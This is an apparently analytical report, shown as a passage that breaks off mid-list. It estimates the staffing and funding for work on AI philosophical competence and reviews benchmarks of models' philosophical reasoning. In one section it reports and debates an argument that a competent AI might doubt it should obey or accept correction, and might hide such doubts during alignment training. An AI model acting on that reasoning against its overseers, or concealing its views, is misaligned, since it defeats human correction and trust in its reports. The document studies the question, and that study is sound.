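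| Philosophers at AI companies | 0 | 6 | None or half of the time of twelve people |
| Contractors who criticise models' arguments | 0 | 3 | Guess |
| Narrow count | 2 | 15 | |
| Forethought, strategy and tools | 3 | 10 | 20% or 75% of 13 staff |
| Formation Research | 2 | 2 | McAleese's figure |
| Cosmos staff | 0 | 5 | None or all of McAleese's figure |
| The other 76 Cosmos projects | 2 | 10 | 90 days each, at a tenth or half of full time |
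| Future of Life Foundation fellows | 0 | 7 | The 2025 fellowship has ended; the high value assumes another like it |
| AI Objectives Institute | 0 | 16 | None or all of McAleese's figure |
| Academics such as Dale and Saad | 1 | 5 | Guess |
| Middle count | 10 | 70 | |
| Remaining time of company philosophers | 12 | 6 | Twelve people, minus any time in the narrow count |
| Academic philosophers of AI | 13 | 200 | A quarter of the time of Ord's fifty, or a guess at the whole field |
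| Occasional advisers to OpenAI | 0 | 4 | None, or 300 people for three days each |
| Wide count | 35 | 280 | |

The guess of 200 for academic philosophy is the least reliable number here. It is four times Ord's figure of fifty, to allow for people outside the circles he knows, and a careful census of philosophy departments could easily halve or double it. The number for OpenAI's advisers is small because it measures the time Sam Altman's "hundreds of moral philosophers" spent advising, rather than how many there were. The low estimate may also count a few people twice, because some of the twelve company philosophers are probably among Ord's fifty.

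The narrow count of 2 to 15 FTEs is not comparable with the "<1 FTE" of 2023, so the difference between them does not show how much the field has grown. The 2023 compilers named only Dai, while the table also includes academics, contractors and small grants. Some real growth is likely, since the Cosmos projects and the competition are recent, but nobody has counted the same kinds of work in both years.

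Dividing 600 by these counts gives the number of technical alignment staff for each person working on philosophical error, and dividing 200 by them gives the number of misuse prevention staff.

| Count | FTEs | Technical alignment staff per person | Misuse-prevention staff per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2–15 | 300–40 | 100–13 |
| Middle | 10–70 | 60–9 | 20–3 |
| Wide | 35–280 | 17–2 | 6–0.7 |

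At the high end of the wide count, more people work on philosophy and AI than on misuse prevention. But most of them are academics outside the narrow count, so this should not reassure anyone who shares Dai's concern. If the engineer in the earlier example asked for someone to test whether her assistant weighs moral considerations well, only people in the narrow count would do that as their job, some for just a few hours a month.

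### What changes the result most

The headcount depends far more on where the field's boundary is drawn than on any other assumption. Moving from the narrow to the wide count multiplies both the low and the high estimates by almost 20. Two people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether the field is tiny because only one of them includes academic philosophy of AI.

Most of the uncertainty in the narrow count comes from AI companies, whose philosophers and contractors make up 9 of the 15 FTEs in the high estimate and none in the low estimate. Without them, the high estimate falls to 6 FTEs, and the number of technical alignment staff per FTE rises from 40 to 100. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many hours they pay people to evaluate and improve their models' philosophical reasoning.

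The estimate for technical alignment matters less. Adding the 1,000 or more people who work on iterative alignment would raise it from 600 to at least 1,600, and the narrow ratios from 40–300 to roughly 110–800. But their work might also indirectly make AI better at philosophy, so they could arguably be counted on the philosophy side of the comparison. Using McAleese's 600 avoids most of this problem, although some of the researchers he counts may also improve models' philosophical reasoning without intending to.

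None of these adjustments makes the narrow count large. It would have to be 60 FTEs to reach even a tenth of the count for technical alignment. Work outside companies makes up 6 at most, so companies would have to fund more than 50. That is not impossible, given how little is known about their contractors, but the public evidence so far consists of two comments on a philosophy blog and some job descriptions that mention character and ethics.

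## How much money does it get, compared with technical alignment and misuse prevention?

Philanthropists may give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, and perhaps half of that will go to technical alignment. Work in the narrow count gets roughly $0.2 million to $3 million a year from sources outside the AI companies. No funder publishes a total for work on philosophical error, so the second figure is based on the budgets of a few groups and guesses about how much of each to include.

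### Philanthropic money for AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

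The best figures for most other funders are the estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant applicants and donors. The table combines the two sources and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
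| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | about 490 | about 1,780 |

The 2026 column is much less certain than the 2025 one. The Longview estimate doubles its growth in the first half of the year. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Some money may also be counted twice, since Coefficient Giving and Longview both direct other donors' money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes.

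Some funding commitments also cover several years, so their totals are not annual spending. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research organisation.

None of these funders separates technical alignment from governance, misuse prevention and field-building. In McAleese's count, 600 of 1,100 people worked on technical safety. If money is divided roughly the same way, technical alignment got about $250 million in 2025 and will get about $900 million in 2026. Its share could be higher, because technical research needs expensive computing power and governance research mostly doesn't.

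Single grants for technical alignment now exceed all the funding that work on philosophical error receives outside academia. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Even before this surge, FAR.AI, a technical safety group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

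### Government and company money

Outside researchers can apply for philanthropic grants, but they can seldom get the money that governments and companies spend on their own staff. In 2023, the UK government announced £100 million in initial funding for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. This sum is hard to compare with the totals above because it is not an annual budget and the institute works on both misuse and models that misbehave on their own.

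No comparable total is available for the AI companies. McAleese listed 85 technical safety staff in total at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Assuming each costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the three companies spend $85 million a year before computing costs. The real figure may be several times larger, because the headcounts may be too low and computing could easily cost more than the staff. An outsider with a good idea about AI philosophical competence could benefit from this money only by getting a job or a contract.

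### Money for misuse prevention

The clearest figures for misuse prevention concern biological weapons. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the investor Jaan Tallinn gives, recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $754,000 for SecureBio in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an EA Forum analysis, puts the fund's biosecurity share at 7% and its AI share at 86%.

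Biosecurity funding is an imperfect proxy for misuse prevention funding. Better protective equipment helps against any pathogen, whether or not AI helped design it, so some of this money would go to the same projects even without AI. The figure also leaves out cybersecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, includes AI misuse among its priorities.

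A reasonable estimate of total philanthropic funding for 2025 is about $70 million. For 2026, the estimate is $275 million, which is Coefficient Giving's $150 million plus half of the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million. These totals exclude spending inside AI companies.

### Searching the grant records

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the fund's grants by name, amount and purpose, and does not contain the terms "metaphilosophy", "philosophical competence", "philosophical reasoning" or "epistemics". The grant with the closest name is $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute.

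Searching by organisation finds more. The fund recommended $103,000 for Forethought, $166,000 for the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities (a research organisation), $149,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. All four could belong at least partly in the middle count. Together they total $478,000, or 1.4% of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in that round.

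The other large funders have no known grants under the first three terms, but there are two near matches. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $15,524 in July 2022 for a university course, which would belong in the wide count (*University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*). The other is a fellowship for philosophers in AI safety. In the comments under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Dai recommended his list of problems to the organisers and said that solving metaphilosophy was "currently the highest on my wish list". They promised to look at the list.

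The term "epistemics" does appear in calls for applications. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice that a University of Washington research centre posted in March, describes a rolling call for programmes and events that lists "AI for epistemics" as an eligible subject. A summer school on how AI could help people reason might qualify, but a researcher who only wants a salary to study philosophical reasoning would not, because the call is for activities such as courses, fellowships and conferences.

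### The nearest large programme

The closest any large funder has come to a dedicated programme is Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on "AI for forecasting and sound reasoning". Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million in total, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects of six months to two years.

Some of the research the call invited belongs in the narrow count. In one suggested test, a tester asks a model to justify an answer, then changes the factor the model cited and checks whether the answer changes too. Suppose the engineer's assistant says harsh penalties are acceptable because the learning agents have no nervous system. A tester could describe agents that do have one and ask again. If the assistant still recommends the penalties, its stated reason was probably not the real one. The call also covered tests of whether models know their own biases,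 whether rewording a question changes their answers, and how they respond to counterarguments.

Coefficient Giving argued that AI companies are likely to leave a gap here because they will mostly improve their models on tasks that are easy to measure and profitable. It expected them to fix blatant factual errors, which customers mind, but added that subtler errors and biases may badly damage a model's reasoning without hurting sales. It also considered whether grants for this work might accidentally speed up AI capabilities, and judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest.

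But philosophy was never the main aim. Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting and expected to fund more projects there. It measures forecasts with proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for giving high probabilities to events that then happen. No later event settles a philosophical claim in this way, so a funder that values measurable accuracy will tend to shift towards forecasting.

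The call closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which ran the call, and would probably support fewer projects than planned. Its funding for this neighbouring subject was therefore likely to fall below the few million dollars it had planned, in a year when its AI safety commitments roughly tripled.

### What funders say

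Hardly any funder has commented on metaphilosophy itself. Replying to a request for a grantmaker's view of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one grantmaker, speaking personally, said the subject seemed pretty interesting. The grantmaker shared the worry about building AGI before civilisation is philosophically competent, and thought it would be sad to send self-replicating probes across the cosmos before knowing what to load them with, but was confused about how to tell whether a researcher was making substantive progress.

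That is a practical obstacle as well as a philosophical one. Someone who gives $200,000 to an interpretability project can check after a year whether its tool predicts what models do, but judging a theory of good philosophical reasoning requires some grasp of good philosophical reasoning. Tests like the one with the changed factor partly avoid this difficulty, since a funder can check them without first settling what philosophy is.

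*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a December 2025 post by a Coefficient Giving director, says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of the AI transition have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders do not receive promising applications. Its examples of gaps include projects to develop and promote better model specifications. This fits Will Aldred's 2024 complaint, since few people can write a fundable proposal without an agenda or mentors. A serious published proposal that funders had rejected would be stronger evidence that they are reluctant, but no such case is on record.

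Some general programmes are open to people working on philosophical error:

- Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations and refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". In Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, the grantmakers also invite ideas that are not on their own list, provided that these would reduce catastrophic risks from AI.
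- The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from anyone and usually gives less than $150,000. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety and governance as its main focus. EA Funds will consider "flourishing futures", which overlaps with Forethought's work, but expects that subject, digital sentience and similar ones to receive a small minority of grants. The fund began with about $1 million.
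- Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and planned further rounds about every three months.

The Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totaling just under $35 million. The grants averaged about $43,000, a suitable size for one person with an unusual idea. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's departing lead doubts that too little time to evaluate grants is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He is more concerned about whether the AI safety community can notice important considerations that it underrates.

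Funders pay for research on some philosophical questions about AI. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offers $55,000 to $100,000 a year to researchers at universities and $80,000 to $125,000 to those it pays directly. A philosopher could apply for one to study whether AI agents can suffer, but there is no equivalent for work on making AI assistants better at thinking about that question.

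Mathematicians also get more funding. In 2026, 12 days after their first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. So an academic discipline can now get a large sum quickly if a prominent member asks for it and the funder believes in the plan.

### Adding up the three counts

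The next table converts the earlier headcounts into thousands of dollars a year. It uses real budgets and grant sizes where these exist. The other figures are based on an assumed cost per full-time person of $100,000 in the low estimate and $200,000 in the high one. The table excludes AI companies.

| What the money pays for | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, narrow work | 120 | 330 | 3% or 8% of its 2026 baseline budget |
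| Four Cosmos projects | 4 | 40 | $1,000 or $10,000 each |
| A doctoral student and part-time academics | 100 | 600 | 1 or 3 FTEs |
| Coefficient Giving, research on sound reasoning | 0 | 2,000 | Nothing, or a fifth of the planned $10 million |
| Narrow count | 200 | 3,000 | |
| Forethought, strategy and tools | 820 | 3,100 | 20% or 75% of the budget |
| The other 76 Cosmos projects | 80 | 760 | As above |
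| Survival and Flourishing Fund, other grants | 0 | 380 | None or all of the three besides Forethought |
| Future of Life Foundation stipends | 0 | 1,500 | No new fellowship, or one like that of 2025 |
| Other groups and academics | 300 | 5,600 | 3 or 28 FTEs |
| Coefficient Giving, rest of the call | 0 | 8,000 | None or all |
| Middle count | 1,400 | 22,000 | |
| Academic philosophers of AI | 1,300 | 40,000 | 13 or 200 FTEs |
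| Wide count | 2,700 | 62,000 | |

The high estimates are generous. They count Coefficient Giving's whole planned call as one year's funding, although it has since reduced the number of projects and some grants would have lasted two years. They also include a second Future of Life Foundation fellowship. According to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, that fellowship was uncertain, but the foundation was still supporting several projects from 2025. An estimate of zero is therefore probably too low.

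Most of the money in the wide count is ordinary university pay. A lecturer who writes about whether language models have beliefs would earn the same salary for writing about Hume, and no AI safety funder could redirect that money.

### The ratios

The lowest ratio in each cell below is the 2025 total for technical alignment or misuse prevention divided by the high estimate for philosophical error. The highest is the 2026 total divided by the low estimate.

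| Count | Millions of dollars a year | Technical alignment dollars per dollar | Misuse-prevention dollars per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2–3 | 80–4,500 | 23–1,400 |
| Middle | 1.4–22 | 11–640 | 3–200 |
| Wide | 2.7–62 | 4–330 | 1–100 |

On the narrow count, a fair central estimate is that technical alignment gets several hundred times as much money as this research. It has 40 to 300 technical staff for each person doing this work. The gap in money is probably wider than the gap in people because philosophers need little computing power, and some of those who do this work are paid for something else or not at all.

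Two thirds of the high narrow estimate comes from one assumption about Coefficient Giving's closed call. If that call funds no research on sound reasoning, the high estimate drops to about $1 million and the lowest ratio rises from 80 to 250.

The gap is also growing. If the forecasts are right, total philanthropic funding for AI safety will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, and there is no sign that the narrow count has grown as fast. However, the ratio may be rising only because there are more ways to spend money on technical alignment. A field with no agenda and few applicants might not have been able to spend three times as much.

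### Money that leaves no public trace

Company pay could change the narrow figures more than anything else. At $1 million each, the twelve philosophers at Anthropic and Google cost $12 million a year. If they spend half their time on making models reason better about philosophy, that work costs $6 million a year, twice the high estimate for everyone outside the companies. Including that $6 million, and adding the $85 million for the companies' technical staff to the spending it is compared with, would reduce the lowest ratio from 80 to about 40. If the philosophers spend no time on this work, the companies' contribution might be only a few contractors' fees.

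Grant records also don't show which topics unrestricted grants fund. Nearly every grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is for "general support", so the recipient decides what to study. If Forethought moved two researchers to AI philosophical competence, no grant record would change. Some grants are not public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has no figure for Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants, and EA Funds intends to leave grants out of its database when the work requires privacy.

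A comparison of funding leaves out unpaid work. Dai's work, for example, is counted in the narrow headcount but adds no dollars to the table above.

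## Will AI companies make AI good at philosophy without dedicated research?

AI companies will probably make their models somewhat better at philosophy even if they never aim to. The leading models have become steadily better at judging philosophical arguments since late 2024, although training works best for tasks with checkable answers. It is much less certain that models will improve as quickly at philosophy as at mathematics and coding, or that they will become reliable on questions that divide philosophers. The more models improve at philosophy through ordinary development, the less it matters that so few people work on this directly.

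### Competence by default

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more children, and solving philosophical puzzles like Newcomb's problem didn't help with that. But selection made people intelligent, and their intelligence also worked for philosophy. Training an AI to be highly capable in many fields might have the same side effect. He expects AI systems to do better than people at philosophy in the long run, because developers want systems that think clearly about important subjects, which is much closer to philosophical competence than reproduction is. Progress could also be quick, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

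The comparison assumes that people know some philosophy. One of his examples is logical positivism, which held, roughly, that claims nobody can verify are meaningless. Serious philosophers once believed it, and he says philosophers now know it is false. The comparison will be of little use to someone who thinks logical positivism only went out of fashion.

He also considers whether an AI might lack something that philosophy requires. For example, an AI that cannot feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. He answers that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that their answers already reflect the view that pointless intense pain is bad. He suggests that if this isn't enough, people could create conscious AIs to do the moral reflection, though their creators would then have to avoid mistreating them.

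His 60% estimate that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions covers any date and any method, so it is broader than an estimate of competence by default. He thought general superintelligence might or might not bring philosophical ability with it. One reason for doubt is that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent. For example, an assistant that assumes only living organisms can suffer could reason perfectly and still torment a million learning agents.

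His impression is that current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, though he describes no test of this. He expects future models to be at least comparable to extremely sharp philosophers. Such models would probably disagree as much as human philosophers do, so he thinks the future would still lose most of its potential value. He would nevertheless prefer them to human decision-makers.

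In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith also expects advanced systems to acquire the ability to do such philosophy by default. By "human-like philosophy" he means reflection that humans would endorse, whether or not it leads to objectively correct answers. An AI needs this ability to apply a concept such as honesty or manipulation to a situation unlike any in its training. But Carlsmith also wants AIs to be disposed to reason this way, and the ability doesn't guarantee the disposition, since a good debater may see the flaw in an argument and use it anyway.

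### Why philosophy might lag

Developers improve models fastest where they can check the results. A company can have a model attempt a programming task many times and reward the attempts that pass its tests. No such test exists for an essay on population ethics. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) gives this as the reason models are typically worse at tasks that no experiment or proof can verify.

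Companies also earn more from models that write code or speed up science than from models that reason well about ethics. Coefficient Giving similarly expected subtle reasoning errors to persist because they don't hurt sales. The incentive would change if poor philosophical judgement began to slow scientific work.

More fundamentally, Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques should happen to work equally well for science and philosophy, when their methods look quite different and people understand those of science much better. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, sets out the opposing view. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science in the same sense as mathematics, which also involves no experiments. He thinks its methods are not starkly different from those of other sciences and that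 it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, an AI that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once.

Dai replied in the comments that mathematics has set theory and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. He said that both are far from perfect but that philosophy has nothing remotely like them, and asked how Williamson would explain that if philosophy is just another science.

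The missing formalism may matter less than Dai thinks, since mathematicians proved theorems for two thousand years before anyone wrote down the axioms of set theory. A commenter in an earlier discussion of Williamson made what seems a better argument, based on feedback. An AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at practical tasks and somebody would correct it, but an AI with a false moral view might never encounter evidence of its mistake.

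The post's writer had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier, but by April thought Dai was more likely to be right, though without much confidence. Even a modest lag could matter if progress is very fast. If AI brought 20 years of scientific progress and 15 years of philosophical progress every year, philosophy would fall another 50 years behind science in a decade.

People also disagree about how much competence is enough. One of Dai's critics asked him whether matching a Harvard philosophy graduate student would be among the last things AI learned to do before it could take over the world. But a good graduate student might not be able to handle the situation that worries Dai, in which an otherwise aligned AI must quickly decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and how to modify itself. The AI can't simply ask its user, who may be no good at philosophy.

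### How well models judge arguments

The best evidence comes from a team at Redwood Research working with Anthropic. Since nobody can grade a model's answer to "Is utilitarianism true?", the team tests whether the model can tell good arguments from bad ones. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). A model reads a text that defends a position and then a critique of it, and rates the critique for qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness. The researchers compare its ratings with those of human experts.

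One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim if some of them are moral beliefs. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

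To rank the models, the researchers took pairs of critiques of the same text. A model that put a pair in the wrong order received a penalty equal to the difference between the two human ratings, so the penalty was largest for confusing a brilliant critique with a terrible one. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for the best model, GPT-5. Newer and larger models generally did better, which suggests that general progress in AI carries over to this kind of philosophy.

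Extra "thinking", the reasoning that models are trained to write before they answer, was much less helpful. The researchers compared ten models with and without it. Six did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, and most of the differences were small. Their best guess is that companies train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, the techniques behind much of the recent progress in mathematics would do little for philosophy. However, all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of thinking.

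The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the team launched in August 2026, combines a larger version of LMCA with two other tests.

| Test | Weight | What the model does | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | States probabilities and preferences, which must satisfy 567 rules of consistency | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | About 100 |

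A score of 0 means random guessing. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Its ceiling is about 85 because the experts do not fully agree. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1.

The best scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. This trend is the strongest evidence for competence by default. But general ability is an imperfect guide to conceptual reasoning, since Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash outscore their companies' other models on many benchmarks but not on this one. The team also built the index to help improve conceptual reasoning, and if companies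 train for it, rising scores will no longer be evidence of what happens by default.

The four Redwood researchers are themselves doing dedicated research. If all four work on it full time, the narrow count rises from 2–15 FTEs to 6–19, or roughly one person for every 30 to 100 technical alignment staff.

### What the scores leave out

DTBench shows most clearly how a model can excel at philosophy tests without settling any philosophical question. Oesterheld and colleagues published an earlier set of questions in 2024, on what they call Newcomb-like problems. In the original problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that visibly contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. People who take only the closed box usually leave richer, but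 others argue that taking both must be better, because the million is already there or not. Similar problems arise when an AI deals with copies of itself, whose choices it can predict from its own.

Epoch AI reports that DTBench has 537 questions on such problems, and that only the 407 with objectively correct answers count towards the score. Guessing would get 40% of those right, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98%. The other 130 are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and are unscored because decision theorists disagree about the answers. A model that reasoned flawlessly from the wrong decision theory could therefore get every scored question right and still make a disastrous commitment in a dispute with another AI.

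The near-perfect DTBench scores also make the index look better than the rest of the evidence. If Opus 5 got full marks on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two tests would be 67, where the ceiling is about 89.

ACCoRD has a similar limit. A model that gives a 30% probability that a learning agent can suffer must not give 40% to the claim that the agent can suffer and that penalising it is wrong. Breaking such a rule reveals an error, but a model could obey every rule while confidently denying all non-human suffering.

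LMCA comes closest to measuring philosophical judgement, but it relies heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other experts also rated some of them, and the experts agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them, so the ratings don't just reflect one researcher's taste. However, a model with better judgement than the raters would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them, so the test can show that a model is approaching these experts' level but not that it has surpassed it.

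### Models as writers of philosophy

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye et al., 2025) compared AI answers with human ones over three years. Sixteen raters in China, nine of them students, first wrote questions that they thought would distinguish humans from AI. Eleven professors then answered one question each, and a language model answered all the questions. The raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

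| Year | Model | AI | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher than the professors on all six qualities in the marking scheme, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). Yet in interviews the same raters insisted that the AI could not be original.

These results do not show that GPT-4.5 was a better philosopher than the professors. Participants received 40 yuan (about $6) a year, so the professors had little reason to spend a day on an answer. The study reports averages for a small panel, without statistical tests. Students may reward clear, fluent writing more than an experienced philosopher would. The blind scoring does show, however, that the students' low opinion of AI was partly prejudice.

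Experience with full-length papers is less favorable to AI. In a comment under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco says that the submissions he suspects of being AI-written tend to "go on for pages saying very little" or have other serious problems. He has seen such papers as both an editor and a referee, and has never had to decide what to do with a good one. But he can't notice a good AI-written paper that looks human, so his experience is better evidence about careless users than about what the best models can do.

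### Mathematics has a test that philosophers lack

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Mathematicians can dispute how important such a result is, but they can check the answer or proof even if they could never have found it.

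Philosophers have no test with that standing. In a February 2026 guest post, *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer noted that the length of software tasks AI could complete had grown from 56 minutes to about 6.5 hours in a year. They wrote that nobody knows how much AI had improved at the tasks philosophers do. The Conceptual Reasoning Index has since given a partial answer for one of those tasks, judging arguments.

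Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, point out that most evaluations of moral reasoning measure whether a model shares human moral attitudes. They instead used a small benchmark, built from encyclopedia articles on ethical theories, to test whether twelve leading models could lay out the steps from a moral principle to a verdict. A model could do this very well and have terrible values, or the reverse. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, an essay competition that Forethought is funding, will add expert judgements of finished work. One commenter on its announcement predicts that the winning methods will mostly patch weaknesses that AI companies would fix anyway.

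A better benchmark might not help with the most important cases. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. If it concluded that insects matter more than humans, its users might not be able to follow the argument well enough to know whether it was right.

### Alignment training may suppress philosophical doubt

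Dai has argued on the EA Forum that companies may damage their models' philosophical competence while trying to make them safe. Since nobody has solved metaethics, he argues, a competent reasoner should be uncertain about the nature of values. On some views that deserve to be taken seriously, an AI should not always serve human values, so an AI that gives these views any weight cannot be certain that it ought to be aligned. For example, if there is an objective morality, it might sometimes require the AI to act against its users' wishes. Or the AI's real values may be whatever it would endorse after long reflection, and these might differ from anyone else's.

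Training for alignment could therefore penalise good philosophical reasoning whenever it leads to that doubt. Dai suggests that the AI might become convinced there is no objective morality, because this belief fits most easily with obedience. It might instead profess uncertainty about ethics in general without applying it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, since an AI wiser than its overseers would have to accept corrections it has good reason to think are wrong. He called the argument a recent realisation and was still unsure how much it should change his views.

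One commenter suggested that some systems could research philosophy without having to apply the results to themselves, others could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and simple tools could just follow instructions. This division might remove much of the conflict, but most companies sell one general assistant that does all three. Another commenter wondered whether alignment might instead produce an AI that openly admits moral uncertainty. That is possible if trainers reward such admissions, but they would also have to tolerate them when the AI is talking about its own obedience.

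There is little direct evidence for or against Dai's claim. Cooper and colleagues had a related worry that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. They found that newer models usually judged arguments better, but gains from greater general ability could easily hide a loss from safety training. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after alignment training.

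*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses some of the materials such a test would need. It scores models on up to 747 of the LMCA critiques as part of its checks on training that gives them a cautious character. But a model could do well on these and still avoid doubting its own values, so the test would also have to include arguments against AI obedience.

### Two deliberate methods

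If competence does not arrive by default, developers could try to produce it. Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to do this. He calls one the escalating ladder:

1. Human philosophers write tests for an AI and grade the quality of its reasoning, whether or not they agree with its conclusions.
2. Developers modify the AI so that it earns better grades, until it reasons somewhat better than most philosophers.
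3. That AI grades the next generation, which developers improve in the same way, and so on.

The ladder depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that the books are very good. LMCA resembles the bottom rung, because its experts grade arguments rather than conclusions. Its team has also tried something like the next rung, by asking one model to grade arguments written by another. They found the grades fairly accurate, but the grading model had a detailed rubric and several examples rated by humans.

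Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan needs. At some level, recognising good philosophy may become as hard as producing it. A LessWrong commenter compared this to chess, where checking whether a move is the best is as hard as finding the best move. Philosophy could be similar if judging an argument means working through every possible objection, every reply to it, and so on.

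Errors could also pass from one generation of models to the next. If Claude Opus 4 had been the grader, it would have rewarded the bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Its successor would have learned to produce more critiques like it, and might have become less able to detect their flaws.

Even perfect grading might not lead to the truth, because an ideal Kantian may reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs separately and trusting the conclusions on which they agree. But he also expects AIs to absorb human intuitions from their training data, so they could agree because they all learned the same mistake. For example, models trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society might well have agreed that slavery was acceptable.

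He considers the other method arguably the most promising. It comes from Carl Shulman, who has long written about the consequences of advanced AI:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple general theories.
2. They test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
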